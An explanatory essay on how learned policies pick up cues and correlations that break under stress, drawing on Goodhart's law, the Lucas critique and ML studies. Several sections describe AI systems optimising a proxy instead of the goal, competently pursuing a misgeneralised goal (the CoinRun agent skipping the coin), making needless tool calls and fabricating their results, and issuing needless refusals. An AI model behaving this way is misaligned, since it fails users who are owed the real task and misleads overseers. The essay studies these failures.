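# Learned policies and correlations that fail under stress

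## What does it mean for a policy to depend on a correlation that fails under stress?

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A thermostat follows a very simple policy that an engineer wrote by hand, such as turning on the heating below 19 degrees. A learned policy comes from data. Engineers collect examples of situations and good responses, or let a program try actions and score the results, and an algorithm adjusts the policy until it does well on that data. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a policy as a function that assigns a probability to each available action in every state of the world.

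A learned policy can only use regularities in the data it was trained on. Some of these hold on almost every ordinary day but fail during the rare events when mistakes do the most harm, such as a market crash, a power cut or an epidemic.

Training data are the examples that shape the policy, and test data are examples that engineers hold back to check it. Both usually come from the same source, so a regularity in one tends to appear in the other. Designers want good performance on everything the system will ever meet. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) points out that nobody can compute this performance, so designers use the average score on a finite sample. The sample score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of the goal it usually tracks.

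A regime is a period or set of conditions in which the relations between variables stay roughly the same. Distribution shift occurs when the data a system receives in use differ from the data it was trained on. Stress is one case of this, a rare regime in which errors are unusually harmful.

Even a small distribution shift can make a policy fail. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three robot policies in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel. All three had been trained on a pool of more than a million recorded robot episodes, and all three picked up the coke instead, a task from a different part of the pool. They then trained a policy further on a real robot, always pairing one instruction with one camera position and a second instruction with another. When they gave the second instruction with the camera in the first position, the robot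 carried out the first instruction.

The camera position was a cue, meaning a feature that predicts the right action in training but isn't what makes that action right. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this distinction for robots that take instructions. Let T be the task in the instruction, U the visual information needed to do it, and Z an irrelevant visual cue. The intended policy chooses its action from U and T, while the faulty one uses U and Z, which works as long as each task comes with its usual cue. Both policies can pass an ordinary test because it keeps the usual pairs. A crossed test, which pairs task A with cue B and task B with cue A, distinguishes the two policies.

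### Two kinds of failure

Suppose a visitor to an unfamiliar town picks a bakery by the length of its queue. This usually works, because people line up for good bread. But when flour runs short, queues form outside any shop that still has bread, so a long queue no longer indicates quality. Worse bakeries may even have longer queues than the best ones, if those sold out at dawn.

The other failure concerns errors that are wrongly assumed to be independent. Suppose a heavy sleeper sets two alarm clocks that run on mains power, and each fails about one morning in a hundred. Multiplying the two failure rates implies that both will fail on one morning in ten thousand, or about once in 27 years. But that calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, and a single power cut stops both clocks. If the power goes off overnight once a year, the sleeper is late once a year. Testing each clock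 separately would not reveal the problem, because each still fails only about one morning in a hundred.

In the bakery example a correlation disappears, while in the clocks example one appears where the sleeper had counted on none. Finance uses the term "correlation breakdown" for both, meaning that correlations differ sharply between quiet and stressed markets. The bakery's problem can also turn into the clocks' problem, because if every visitor judges bread by the queue, they all eat badly in the same week when the queue stops indicating good bread.

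### False cues, and true relations with a limited range

A correlation that fails may have been empty all along, or it may have been perfectly real while it lasted.

*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) gives a simple example of a spurious correlation, in which a background texture always appears with the object a robot must pick up. The texture has no bearing on how to grasp the object, so a sound policy would satisfy P(a | u, v) = P(a | u), where a is the action, u is the information that matters for the task (the object's shape and position) and v is the texture. In other words, once the policy has the object's shape and position, the texture should not affect how it acts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the subject, notes that even a correlation with a coefficient of exactly one can be spurious.

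Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, uses wedding rings as an example of a real correlation that can fail. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, less reliably, births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation would no longer hold. Steele insists that it was never spurious; it depended on the institutions of the period that produced the data.

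The ring example doesn't fit perfectly, because rings don't cause births; customs linked both to marriage. A tax credit for investment is a better example. It does cause firms to invest, but how much they invest depends on how long they expect the credit to last. The size of this real causal effect therefore depends on the policy regime.

A designer should want a robot to ignore the background texture altogether. But a policy that ignored every relation that holds only within a limited range would lose a lot of useful information, so for those relations the designer should want some check that conditions are still within that range.

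### What breaks the correlation

Sometimes conditions change because of events that the policy did not cause, such as a flour shortage, a storm that brings down a power line, or a jump in the price of oil. The policy's designer can only try to include such conditions in the training data or plan for when they occur.

A correlation can also break because somebody optimises a proxy. Karwowski and colleagues use the example of exams. Knowledge of a subject normally goes along with the ability to pass exams in it, but if the incentive is strong enough, some students will cheat, which raises their marks without increasing their knowledge. A learning algorithm can likewise raise a score without advancing the goal, with no intention to deceive, because it finds whatever raises the score. The early gains are often genuine, so the later ones are easy to trust. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in a simple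 model that the harm from over-optimising depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal takes extreme values.

People subject to a policy also optimise. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, analyse a case in which a statistician fits a scoring model to honest historical records and then publishes it. Future applicants then have a reason to doctor their figures. If all the figures are equally hard to doctor, they alter those with the largest weights most. The historical records contain no such manipulation because the model did not exist when they were made.

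Finally, many actors can rely on the same regularity until their combined use breaks it. A back road is quick because few drivers know about it. Once a navigation app sends thousands of cars there, it becomes the slowest way across town, and everyone who took the advice is late together. Both failures happen at once, even though each driver acted reasonably. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point to the same effect in finance, where any trade changes the market it takes place in (traders call this market impact). The costliest examples have come from financial crises.

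In real cases these causes come mixed. The episode that gave the whole subject its best-known slogan is a good illustration.

### Goodhart's remark

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, the total of cash and various kinds of deposit, to control inflation. There are several definitions of money, and each gives a different total, or aggregate. Countries tended to choose the aggregate that had so far kept the steadiest relation to national income, as the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018).

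The Bank of England had grounds for confidence in such relations. In 1972 Price, a Bank economist, concluded that his equations explained past movements of money well enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy". Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* quotes that conclusion and re-examines it against newer data. The UK authorities had changed their whole approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984) describes the experience that followed as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

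Goodhart presented that paper at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia says it contains the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. He said that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

By 1975 the relations between money and income had broken down in many countries, but those countries had also just gone through an oil shock, a sharp rise in inflation and a boom and bust in property. Goodhart grants that these disturbances would have weakened the relations somewhat on their own, but he was struck that the worst breakdowns seemed to occur in the monetary aggregates that governments had chosen as targets.

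Comparing the chosen aggregates with the unchosen ones is reasonable, because the shocks hit both, but it provides thin evidence. Officials had picked each target for its outstanding past record, and such a record usually owes something to luck, so the target was likely to do worse later even if nobody used it to guide policy. Losing that luck would bring the target back towards the other aggregates, but would not by itself make it worse than them. Goodhart calls the law a humorous, throwaway line that rested on "just some limited empirical observation".

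He does offer a reason why pressure should matter. People who face a target adjust their behaviour to meet it. The authority that set the target also wants to look successful, so it may change its own conduct or ignore manipulation it notices.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version applies well beyond central banking. Manheim and Garrabrant remark in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that people have stretched the law until its meaning is perhaps ambiguous, and that both it and the Lucas critique began as narrower claims.

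### The Lucas critique

The American economist Robert Lucas published his critique in 1976. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, took aim at the large statistical models that economists used to compare possible government policies. Such a model has the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x includes the things a government sets (tax rates, for instance), ε is random disturbance, and θ is a list of numbers that economists estimate from past data. To compare two policies, they fed different values of x into the model and left θ alone.

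Lucas objected that θ summarises how households and firms make decisions, and those decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. If the government changes its rule for setting x, expectations change, and so does θ. He therefore wrote it as θ(λ), where λ describes the government's rule.

His tax-credit example shows how large the error can be. Earlier estimates of what an investment credit does had treated every change in the credit as permanent. Lucas let the credit switch on and off at random, with firms knowing the odds. In his model the effect of switching it on is proportional to

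1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

where r is the cost of capital, δ the rate at which equipment wears out, q the chance that an absent credit appears next year, and p the chance that a present one stays. If the credit almost never appears but is permanent once it does (q near 0, p near 1), the expression comes to r + δ. If it appears often and never lasts (q near 1, p near 0), it comes to 2 + r − δ. With r at 0.14 and δ at 0.15, the second figure is about seven times the first, because firms rush to buy while the offer lasts. A more realistic pattern, five years off and one year on, gives a ratio of about 4.5. These are calculations from a model in which firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected a better treatment of delays to lower the 4.5 somewhat. Even so, the standard method could be wrong by a factor of several.

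He made a similar argument about inflation and output. In his model, sellers see their own price rise and cannot tell whether demand for their goods has grown or all prices are going up, so surprise inflation leads them to produce more. While average inflation stays constant, there is a stable trade-off between inflation and output in the data. A government that tries to exploit it with permanently higher inflation gets no lasting increase in output, because sellers come to expect the higher rate.

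Lucas praised the models for forecasting well in the short term, but he argued that their success under existing rules is no evidence about what would happen under different ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly argue that testing an algorithm on a fixed dataset misses any change the algorithm itself will cause once it is in use.

### How the two differ

Goodhart regards his law as containing the core of Lucas's critique and as somewhat more general, since it also covers an authority that changes its own behaviour. But Lucas derived his conclusion from a theory of how people decide, while Goodhart generalised from a few bad years. A change in the rules that people notice is enough for Lucas's argument to apply, even if nobody puts pressure on a particular regularity. His argument also doesn't predict that the relation will collapse, and in the tax-credit example it gets several times stronger.

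Neither argument helps much with the robot that based its actions on the camera position. Both are about people who react, but nobody was reacting to the robot, and the camera position had never had anything to do with the right action.

Steele calls Goodhart's law more pessimistic than the Lucas critique because Lucas thought the effects of some policy changes might be predictable. If the government announces a new rule and people understand it, an economist who has modelled their decisions has some hope of predicting how they will respond. Hennessy and Goodhart apply this remedy to scoring models. They work out how applicants would manipulate their figures under a given set of weights, then adjust the model to cancel the effect. The correction works in their analysis because the statistician knows what manipulation costs each applicant. Lucas's remedy is similarly limited, since he could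 not conceive of any model that would predict the consequences of arbitrary, unannounced changes of policy.

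## Why does ordinary training produce such policies?

Most training algorithms minimize a policy's average error across all the examples. Examples of stress are rare, so they contribute little to that average, and a policy that does badly under stress can still have a lower average error than a sounder one.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy can base its decisions on a cue or on a sound feature. The cue gives the right answer 95% of the time in calm conditions but only 20% of the time under stress. The sound feature gives the right answer 90% of the time in both. If 1% of the data comes from stress, the average accuracies are

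cue: 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 94.25%

sound feature: 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 90%

Training for average accuracy will therefore produce a policy that uses the cue. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the cue is more accurate on that data. Testing on held-out examples leads to the same choice. Of 1,000 test cases, about ten come from stress, and a policy that uses the cue gets two of them right, while one that uses the sound feature gets nine. But the policy that uses the cue also gets about 50 more of the calm cases right, which outweighs the seven it loses under stress.

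If s is the share of stress cases in the training data, the cue's accuracy is 0.95 − 0.75s, which stays above 90% until s reaches about 6.7%. Engineers could include six times as many stress cases as they expect to encounter and still get a policy that relies on the cue.

Accuracy counts every error equally, though. Suppose an error in calm conditions costs 1 and an error under stress costs 100. The expected cost per decision is then

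cue: 0.99 × 0.05 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.80 × 100 ≈ 0.85

sound feature: 0.99 × 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.10 × 100 ≈ 0.20

When a stress error counts 100 times as much as a calm one, the policy with the higher accuracy has more than four times the expected loss of the other. The cue becomes the worse choice once the ratio reaches about seven.

Ideally, the policy would use the cue in calm conditions and the sound feature under stress. Even if it detected stress perfectly, its accuracy would be 94.95%, only 0.7 percentage points higher than if it always used the cue. So training for accuracy only weakly rewards learning when to switch, even though switching would cut the expected cost from 0.85 to 0.15.

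The standard name for this kind of training is empirical risk minimisation. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, write the overall risk of a model h as

R(h) = Σ π(G) R(G, h)

where G runs over the groups that make up the population, π(G) is each group's share of it, and R(G, h) is the model's average loss on that group. In the example the groups are calm and stress. Unless designers build the extra harm into the loss, a group's influence on training depends only on how common it is.

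Ordinary training can also produce a model that is less accurate for some groups of people. Gourabathina and colleagues trained a model this way on MIMIC-IV, a set of intensive-care records, and grouped patients by combination of race and gender. The model was right 80.0% of the time on average but 72.1% of the time for its worst group. On a registry of heart patients the gap was smaller, with 95.1% accuracy on average and 93.3% for the worst group. Such gaps needn't come from a cue, since a model may have too few examples of a group to learn from.

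Designers can give the rare group more weight only if they know which group it is. During the covid pandemic, the patient groups that mattered clinically changed with new variants, vaccination and treatment.

### A cue with no advantage

In the worked example, the cue at least predicts better than the sound feature on ordinary days. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that a model trained with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can also pick up a cue that adds no new information.

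The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It could search the web or run Python code while working on a question. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual questions, for which a search is useful, and half were maths problems, for which Python is useful. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, whichever tools it had used.

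Before training, the researchers added a cue to every factual question but not to the maths problems. In one run the cue was a line of made-up metadata listing a web index as the question's source. In another it was a tag with the word "reference", and in a third it was an instruction about how to format the answer. None of these cues shows whether a search is necessary, and anyone can tell a factual question from a maths problem without them.

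The researchers then gave the model maths problems in a paired test, which runs the same case with and without the cue. They measured

Δ = (search rate with the cue) − (search rate without it)

The problem is otherwise identical, so any consistent difference is due to the cue. The tests used DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems held out of training.

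| Cue on the factual training questions | Extra searches on DeepMath (percentage points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index line | 19.9 | 39.2 |
| "Reference" tag | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Answer-format instruction | 21.7 | 9.5 |

The model searched the web on 40.1% of the GSM8K problems with the web-index line and on 0.9% without it. When the model was trained on the same questions without a cue, adding one at test time raised its search rate by less than two percentage points.

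These searches often did no visible harm because the model could ignore what it found. The web-index line lowered GSM8K accuracy by 1.4 points, so someone who checked only the answers could easily have missed a 39-point change in behaviour. The answer-format instruction lowered GSM8K accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, attaching code-like cues, such as the first line of a Python script, to the maths problems and looking for unnecessary Python on factual questions. They found almost no more than in a model trained without cues. Their explanation is that the model had learned to search but not to use Python, so the cues could not become a trigger for using it. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%.

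But the cues also differed in meaning, so the researchers swapped them. When they put the code-like cues on the factual questions, unnecessary searches rose by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search. When they put the search-like cues on the maths problems, unnecessary use of Python rose by at most 2.2 points. The effect was strong only when the model had learned the tool and the cue also suggested it.

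The swap is good evidence that meaning matters. The evidence about competence is weaker, because it compares a tool the model learned with one it didn't, and the two tasks differ in many other ways. A stronger test would train the model on maths until it learned to use Python, then check whether the code-like cues began to work.

The effect also depended on how reliably the cue accompanied search in training. With the answer-format instruction, extra searches on DeepMath fell from 21.7 points at a perfect correlation to 11.7 when 80% of the cued examples involved search, and to zero at 70%. These results suggest a threshold, but each level had only one training run.

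To remove the habit, Yang and colleagues had another model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary, and they deducted 0.5 from the reward for each one that wasn't:

total reward = reward for the answer − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

Searches on maths problems then fell to 0.3% or less, with or without a cue, and accuracy held up. This approach requires a judge that can recognise an unnecessary action during training. That is easy when a model searches the web to solve a sum, but it would be much harder for a decision whose value becomes clear only in an emergency.

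The experiment is synthetic. The researchers invented the cues and paired them with one kind of question far more consistently than most real data would. They trained one fairly small model for only 30 steps and did not repeat any run. The 39-point figure shows that the effect can be large, but not how often it occurs in practice.

But developers create similar cues by accident. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines post-training, the stage that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant. Developers combine many datasets at this stage, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. In the data for Tülu 3, an open model, one maths dataset contained far more LaTeX (a code for typesetting formulas) than the others. Most of its answers also used a Python maths library, although Tülu 3 had no way to run Python.

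When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other maths problems without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often. It then made up the results, and its accuracy fell. Further training that rewarded correct maths answers had not removed this behaviour.

They also traced a stranger error to about 250 examples that trained the model to reject false premises, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" After this training, the model also rejected the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Retraining with fewer of these examples, or with added questions about true inventions, reduced the error, which is good evidence that the examples caused it.

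### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) made the same problem well known with an earlier experiment. It used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent (the program that plays) was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

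The agent still avoided the obstacles, so it hadn't lost its skill. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Goal misgeneralisation can cause more harm because the system competently does the wrong thing instead of ceasing to work.

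"Move right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward in every training level, so which goal the agent learns depends on which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect that to be the simpler goal, or the one that gives more frequent feedback.

Training can even produce different results in different parts of one system. Their agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest just before the end wall, where the coin had always been. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

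Another of their games is closer to a change of regime. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and picking up every one led to more reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so the extra keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

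*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the earlier CoinRun training and found that the agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels. A baseline that ignored the coin still got it in 55.5% of levels by running into it. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues saw a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

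In the worked example, by contrast, even 6% of stress cases weren't enough. An agent that goes for the coin loses nothing on ordinary levels, so a few exceptions can be enough to make training favor it. But if a cue gives better results on ordinary days, the exceptions have to outweigh that advantage.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises expected reward, which is an average over environments, but not under an objective that minimises the worst expected regret. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable result. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods did better than maximising expected reward, but they didn't always find the policy that the theory requires.

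### Correlations that a policy creates for itself

In CoinRun, the designers created a misleading correlation by putting the coin in the same place every time. A policy can also create one through its own behavior. Suppose a delivery driver always loads the van in the same order. After a while, the driver can find each parcel by its place on the shelf without reading the label, but this stops working when a colleague loads the van in a different order.

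*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding and demonstrates it with a maze that has a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal showing which goal to reach. It earns 1 for reaching the matching goal, loses 1 for reaching the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for every step. It can always see its own location but sees the signal only at the start, so it seems to need to remember the signal.

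Early in training the agent wanders, and its location is unrelated to the signal. Once it learns the shortest route to each goal, it always takes the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one. Its location then indicates which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still reach the right goal every time. The correlation between location and signal exists only because the agent behaves this way.

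The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one route to the other, and it could no longer choose the right goal. The agent could have reached the same places in the original maze, but they were off its usual path.

In the mathematical version, Φ(s) is the part of the situation s that the policy takes into account, here just the location. The policy π confounds it if, for some action a,

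R(Φ(s), a) ≠ R(do(Φ(s)), a)

where R is the reward while the agent follows π, or if the same kind of inequality holds for what happens next. The "do" means that something outside the agent's routine sets the location. When the agent reaches the green goal by its usual route, the reward is always +1. If somebody puts it there regardless of the signal, the reward may be +1 or −1.

More training can make this worse. Suau and colleagues used PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from the agent's latest behaviour. The agent's score in the altered maze rose at first, then fell as it settled on particular routes, while its score in the original maze stayed high. DQN, an algorithm that also learns from stored past experience, handled the ice when it stored 100,000 past steps. It got worse when it kept only the last 10,000, because nearly all of those steps eventually came from the same routine.

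Random actions can take an agent off its usual path. With 20% of the agent's actions replaced by random ones, PPO kept its performance in the icy maze, but this wasn't enough in another test, where the agent had to collect a key before opening a door. Random actions are also a poor option for systems whose mistakes are dangerous, so those systems may get the least practice away from their usual path.

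Suau and colleagues worked with very simple grid worlds and leave open how common the problem is in realistic settings. They point to earlier studies in which agents relied on a timer, their own posture or their previous actions to choose their next action. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, cites five studies that reported some form of policy confounding. It also distinguishes the problem from a similar one in imitation learning, where the misleading correlations come from someone else's behaviour.

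### Copying an expert

In imitation learning, a policy learns from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains it to predict what the expert did in each situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a policy that sees the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. On the road, that policy never starts braking, because the light comes on only after it brakes. A policy trained with the dashboard covered has to learn from the pedestrians and the road, and it drives better.

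The researchers tested this by adding the expert's previous action to the policy's input in several standard control tasks and video games. Despite the extra information, the policies either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely. In the game Pong, the extra information made the policy better at predicting the expert's moves on held-out recordings but worse at playing.

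de Haan and colleagues also drew attention to earlier driving results from Wang and colleagues, who had trained policies in a realistic video game. A policy that could see the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that couldn't. When the policies drove by themselves, though, the one without that history went almost twice as far and had an average of 3.4 collisions instead of 6.5. The collision figures varied a lot, but an ordinary test on recordings would have picked the wrong policy.

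Ordinary training produces such policies because experts tend to repeat their last action. A driver who is braking now will probably still be braking a moment later, so copying the last action is usually right. It fails at the moments that matter most, when the driver has to start or stop braking.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* proposed finding the true causes by training policies that ignored different parts of the input, then asking the expert or trying the policies out. Seven years later, the problem still has no general solution. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes two common versions: cars that stay stopped because they are already stopped, and policies that copy their previous action. Each version has needed either its own fix or repeated, expensive questions to the expert. Nobody has shown that a fix for one version works for another.

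Researchers also disagree about the cause. At least one study rejects causal confusion as the explanation and attributes the failures to the difference between the situations the expert encountered and those the policy gets into. The two explanations overlap, because the dashboard light causes trouble only once the policy starts to drive, but they suggest different remedies. Hiding the light should help if the policy has learned the wrong cause, but if the problem is unfamiliar situations, the policy needs demonstrations of how to handle them.

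An expert's recordings can also contain accidental cues unrelated to past actions. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf in one of two directions, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. The demonstrations linked a white background with a horizontal pull. Against that background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, making that book fall, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised the success rate to 84%.

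### Do more capable models rely less on cues?

A more capable model might rely on the cue less or more. It may be able to use the sound feature more accurately, and if that feature's accuracy in the worked example rose from 90% to 95%, the cue would no longer be better on average. But a more capable model can also detect subtler cues, and in Yang and colleagues' experiment the model formed the habit only around the tool it had learned to use.

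*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the broadest comparison of model sizes. It tested 194 models that match images with text, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, and measured accuracy on the worst group, the combination of answer and cue that a model handled least well. One task was to identify whether a person had blond hair, with gender as the misleading cue. Another was to identify a type of car, with the background and a nearby object as misleading cues.

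Larger models tended to do better on the hair test. The rank correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48, where 1 would mean that a larger model always did better. On the car test, which had two misleading cues, the correlation was only 0.05.

Larger models often have better training data too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger ones scored 2.6 points higher on ordinary image recognition, and did better in almost every comparison. On the worst groups, they scored 0.6 points lower in the hair test and 4.2 points lower in the car test. Size therefore didn't reliably help the worst groups, but the car result was too uneven to conclude that it does harm, with the larger model doing better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13.

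Results for language models are mixed as well. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) tested whether irrelevant features of retrieved documents, such as their format, affected the answers models gave from them. Robustness generally increased with model size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, but at 72 billion it fell for three of the five kinds of feature.

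The three sizes of Tülu 3 share the same fine-tuning data, so Murray and colleagues could make a cleaner comparison. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, followed the accidental cues most consistently, but the 405-billion model still followed them to a significant degree.

The researchers also used an automated search to look for misplaced behaviour in commercial models. In the search for needless refusals, all 75 final outputs were real failures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with only 1% for the larger Claude Opus 4.5. But Opus did slightly worse than both in the search for answers with unnecessary code. Because the search was designed to find failures, these figures don't indicate how often ordinary users would see such failures.

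Intuition can act as a cue too, because the obvious answer is usually right. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested whether models could reason about the effects of public policies when the true result was surprising. On the harder version of these questions, GPT-4.1 scored 43.2%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing, and the newer GPT-5.2 did much better. But the larger Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on counter-intuitive cases, scoring 64.8% compared with 73.5%.

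Giving a model more time to reason doesn't always help. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant mathematical statements to trivial questions. One question asked how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

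When predicting grades, some models that reasoned for longer abandoned sensible assumptions and relied on plausible but irrelevant features. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this, so the models could use the right features once they had seen how those features related to grades.

Those models are more than a year old, but a test of newer ones found a similar gap between what a model can do and what it does unprompted. *DecoyCount* (2026) gave six models visual counting problems that included a tempting wrong answer. GPT-6 Astra had the best unaided score in five of the seven types of problem, but no model got half the questions right without help, and five of the six gave the tempting answer more often than the correct one. Hints about what to count improved the scores, most of all for the model with the best unaided score. Even the most capable model often failed to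 identify what to count on its own.

In Sarridis and colleagues' comparison, training data predicted robustness better than model size did. On the car test, worst-group accuracy had a correlation of 0.41 with the amount of training data and almost none with model size. Data selection mattered too. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of about 2.5 billion.

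## Can optimisation itself destroy the correlation?

In most of the experiments above, the correlation failed because somebody changed the conditions, for example by moving the coin or icing the maze. Optimisation can also break a correlation while conditions stay the same, by pushing the measure to values that used to be rare. Goodhart suspected that something like this happens with monetary targets.

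Suppose a talent scout times thousands of runners with a stopwatch that is usually accurate to a tenth of a second but occasionally starts late and records a time that is far too fast. If the scout calls back the faster half of the runners, these mistakes hardly matter. But if the scout calls back only the runner with the best recorded time, that is probably an ordinary runner whose timing started late. The stopwatch is equally reliable in both cases, and only the scout's selectiveness differs.

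El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe such situations with a simple model,

M = G + ξ

where G is the true goal, M is the measure that people optimise, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between them. They first assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, as it is with the stopwatch. If ε² is the variance of ξ divided by the variance of G, the correlation between M and G over all candidates is

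ρ = 1 / √(1 + ε²)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang model optimisation as keeping only the top fraction α of candidates, ranked by M. They then calculate the correlation between M and G among those that remain.

### Light and heavy tails

The result depends mainly on the tail (the extreme end) of the discrepancy's probability distribution. Very large errors are extremely rare if the tail is light, as in a normal distribution, but comparatively common if it is heavy. In a power law, which has a heavy tail, doubling the size of an error always divides its probability by about the same number.

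When the goal and the discrepancy are both normal, the correlation fades slowly and never becomes negative. Here are the figures for an overall correlation of 0.9:

| Candidates kept | Correlation of M and G among them | Their average G (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| Top 1% | 0.54 | 2.4 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.43 | 3.6 |
| Top millionth | 0.36 | 4.5 |

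The measure gets worse at ranking the remaining candidates, but stricter selection still finds better ones.

A power-law discrepancy can do real damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an error whose probability density falls as x to the power −b. Once such an error has passed some level, it overshoots that level by an average amount proportional to the level itself. For a high enough cut-off m, a candidate with goal score g that passes therefore has an average measured score of

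m + (m − g) / (b − 2)

With b = 3.5 and a cut-off of 2, a perfect candidate (g = 1) needs an error of at least 1 to pass, and those who pass have an average score of 2.67. A worthless candidate (g = 0) needs an error of at least 2, and those who pass have an average score of 3.33. Among the few candidates of either kind who pass, the worthless ones tend to score higher, so g and the score are negatively correlated.

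As selection becomes stricter, the average goal score first rises, then falls sharply, and finally returns to the average for all candidates. The strictest selection is therefore harmful only compared with stopping earlier. The scout who picks the runner with the single best time does as well, on average, as someone who picks a runner at random.

If the goal also follows a power law, the correlation depends on which tail is heavier. It approaches 1 when the goal's tail is heavier, because an extreme score then usually reflects an exceptional candidate. If the discrepancy's tail is sufficiently heavier, the correlation eventually turns negative.

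### How selective is too selective?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed discrepancies, which is to keep no smaller a fraction of candidates than

α ≈ ε = √(ρ⁻² − 1)

For ρ = 0.9, the limit is √(1/0.9² − 1), or about 48%, so a measure that most people would consider excellent justifies discarding only about half of the candidates. For ρ = 0.99, the limit is about 14%. Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

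If the errors are normal instead, El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider selection safe down to roughly α = exp(−1/(2ε²)), which for ρ = 0.99 is about one candidate in 50 billion. Two measures with the same overall correlation can therefore differ enormously in how far they can be optimised safely, and the correlation can't be used to tell them apart.

The rule is only a rough guide. It leaves out a constant that depends on the distributions, and it makes no sense for correlations below about 0.71, where it would require keeping more candidates than there are. It can also be far too strict. In one example with a heavy-tailed goal, ε was 1/256, but the harm appeared only when selection kept about one candidate in 4 million.

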